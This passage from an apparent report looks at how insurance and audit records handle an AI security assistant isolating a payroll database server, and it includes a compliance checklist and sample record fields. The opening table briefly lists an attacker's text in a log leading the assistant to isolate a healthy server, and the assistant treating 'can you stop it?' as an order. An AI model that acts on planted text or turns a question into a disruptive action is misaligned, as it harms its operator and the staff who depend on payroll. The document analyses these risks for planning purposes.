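| An intruder was on PAY-DB-02, and the duty manager approved the isolation | Yes, by the intruder | Whether the isolation made the loss larger than necessary |
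| An intruder stole the executor's secret and isolated the server | Yes | Whether the company had protected the secret as it claimed |
| An attacker's text in a log led the assistant to isolate a healthy server | Unclear, because the attacker never signed in | Whether planting text counts as an attack on the system |
| The assistant took "can you stop it?" as an order | No | Whether the policy covers an outage without any attack |

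A poor decision within an agent's authority is the hardest case to insure under a policy written for intrusions. Morgan Lewis argues that it may look more like an operational or professional liability loss than a cyber event, but notes that cyber cover may still apply if the agent causes a type of event the policy covers, such as a network interruption. Cover then depends on whether the policy requires the interruption to have a malicious cause.

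Some cyber policies cover "system failure", which usually means an unplanned outage without an attack. Some also cover a voluntary shutdown that the company orders to limit an attack. If an assistant isolates a machine by mistake, the resulting outage might fit either category or neither. The insurer could argue that the outage wasn't unplanned, because the company's own system ordered it, and that there was no attack for a shutdown to limit. Before buying a policy, a company that uses an assistant with write access should ask the insurer to state explicitly whether it covers such an outage.

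Even if a policy covers the event, it may not cover all of the resulting loss. Business interruption cover usually pays for lost income and extra expenses, but only after a waiting period, often several hours. A late payroll doesn't reduce a company's sales. Its main costs may be overtime for the people who repair the payment run, compensation for employees and possibly fines, and a policy may exclude some of these.

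If an outside company runs the SOC, its contract may matter as much as the policy. Morgan Lewis recommends comparing the indemnities in such contracts with who actually controls the credentials, configuration and monitoring. If the provider holds the executor's secret but has excluded liability for outages, the customer would bear the loss.

Misstatements on an insurance application are a separate risk. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. Similarly, a security manager might write that a person approves every response action, unaware that attack disruption can act automatically even on devices set to the "Semi" level. If the insurer later found in the logs that a device had been isolated without approval, it could argue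 that the application was false. The application should list the actions that run automatically and the limits on them.

Approval records can help a claim by showing that a duty manager acted reasonably on the evidence she had, or hurt it by showing that she approved an isolation request four seconds after it appeared.

### Checking the PAY-DB-02 record

Suppose the company is a bank that operates in the EU and New York, keeps PAY-DB-02 on the same network as its card systems, and has decided to follow the six agencies' advice. The record from the previous section was designed to settle disputes about the isolation, and it meets many but not all of these requirements.

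| Strictest requirement | Source | In the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people | DORA standards | Yes, if each account name belongs to one person |
| Approver independent of the requester | DORA standards | Partly. The names differ, but their departments are missing |
| Approval before a high-impact action | Six-agency guidance | Yes, two seconds before the command |
| Time, outcome, origin and affected system | PCI DSS | Yes |
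| Synchronised clocks | DORA standards | Partly. The times are in UTC, but the reference clock is missing |
| Expected outcome and effect on security | DORA standards | No |
| A way back, planned in advance | DORA standards | No. The record shows only the later release |
| Reason for skipping the normal procedure | NIS2 regulation | No. It says only "emergency change" |
| Review and approval afterwards | DORA standards | No |
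| Tools the agent used | Six-agency guidance | No. It lists the evidence but not the calls |
| Retention period | New York regulation | No |

The NIS2 regulation wouldn't normally apply to a bank's own SOC, but it would if an outside provider ran the SOC. Explaining the emergency takes one sentence, so the bank may as well include the explanation.

Some of the missing facts exist elsewhere. The approval page told the duty manager that payroll would stop until someone released the server, and the MCP client logged each tool call under the same trace identifier. An auditor could find both, but only if nobody has deleted those logs in the meantime. Copying them into the record is safer. The additional fields might look like this:

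```
{
  "approver_unit":   "IT operations, separate from the SOC",
  "clock_source":    "internal time server 2",
  "why_emergency":   "possible intruder, next change meeting Monday",
  "expected_effect": "payroll stops until release",
  "security_effect": "no database logs or backups while isolated",
  "way_back":        "release from EDR console, then restart job",
  "tool_calls":      ["list_alerts", "get_connections",
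                      "file_proposal"],
  "review":          "2026-09-28, change team, approved",
  "keep_record":     "until 2032-04-30",
  "keep_full_text":  "until 2029-09-30, unless a claim is open"
}
```

While the server is isolated, the database can't send its logs to the SOC's central store or complete its nightly backup, a security effect that is easy to overlook. The review might conclude that the bank should have copied the logs by another route before it released the server on Sunday.

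The two deletion dates follow from New York's rules. The bank would file its certification for 2026 in April 2027. If the five years for supporting documents run from that filing, the bank must keep the short record until April 2032. The full text of the prompt, the alerts and the model's output is part of the audit trail for a serious security event, so the bank keeps it for three years, until September 2029.

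In September 2029 the bank can destroy the encryption key for the full text, unless an insurance claim or a lawsuit about the isolation is still open. Keeping everything until 2032 would be simpler, but privacy rules and the DORA standard on incident evidence weigh against keeping the sensitive full text longer than necessary.
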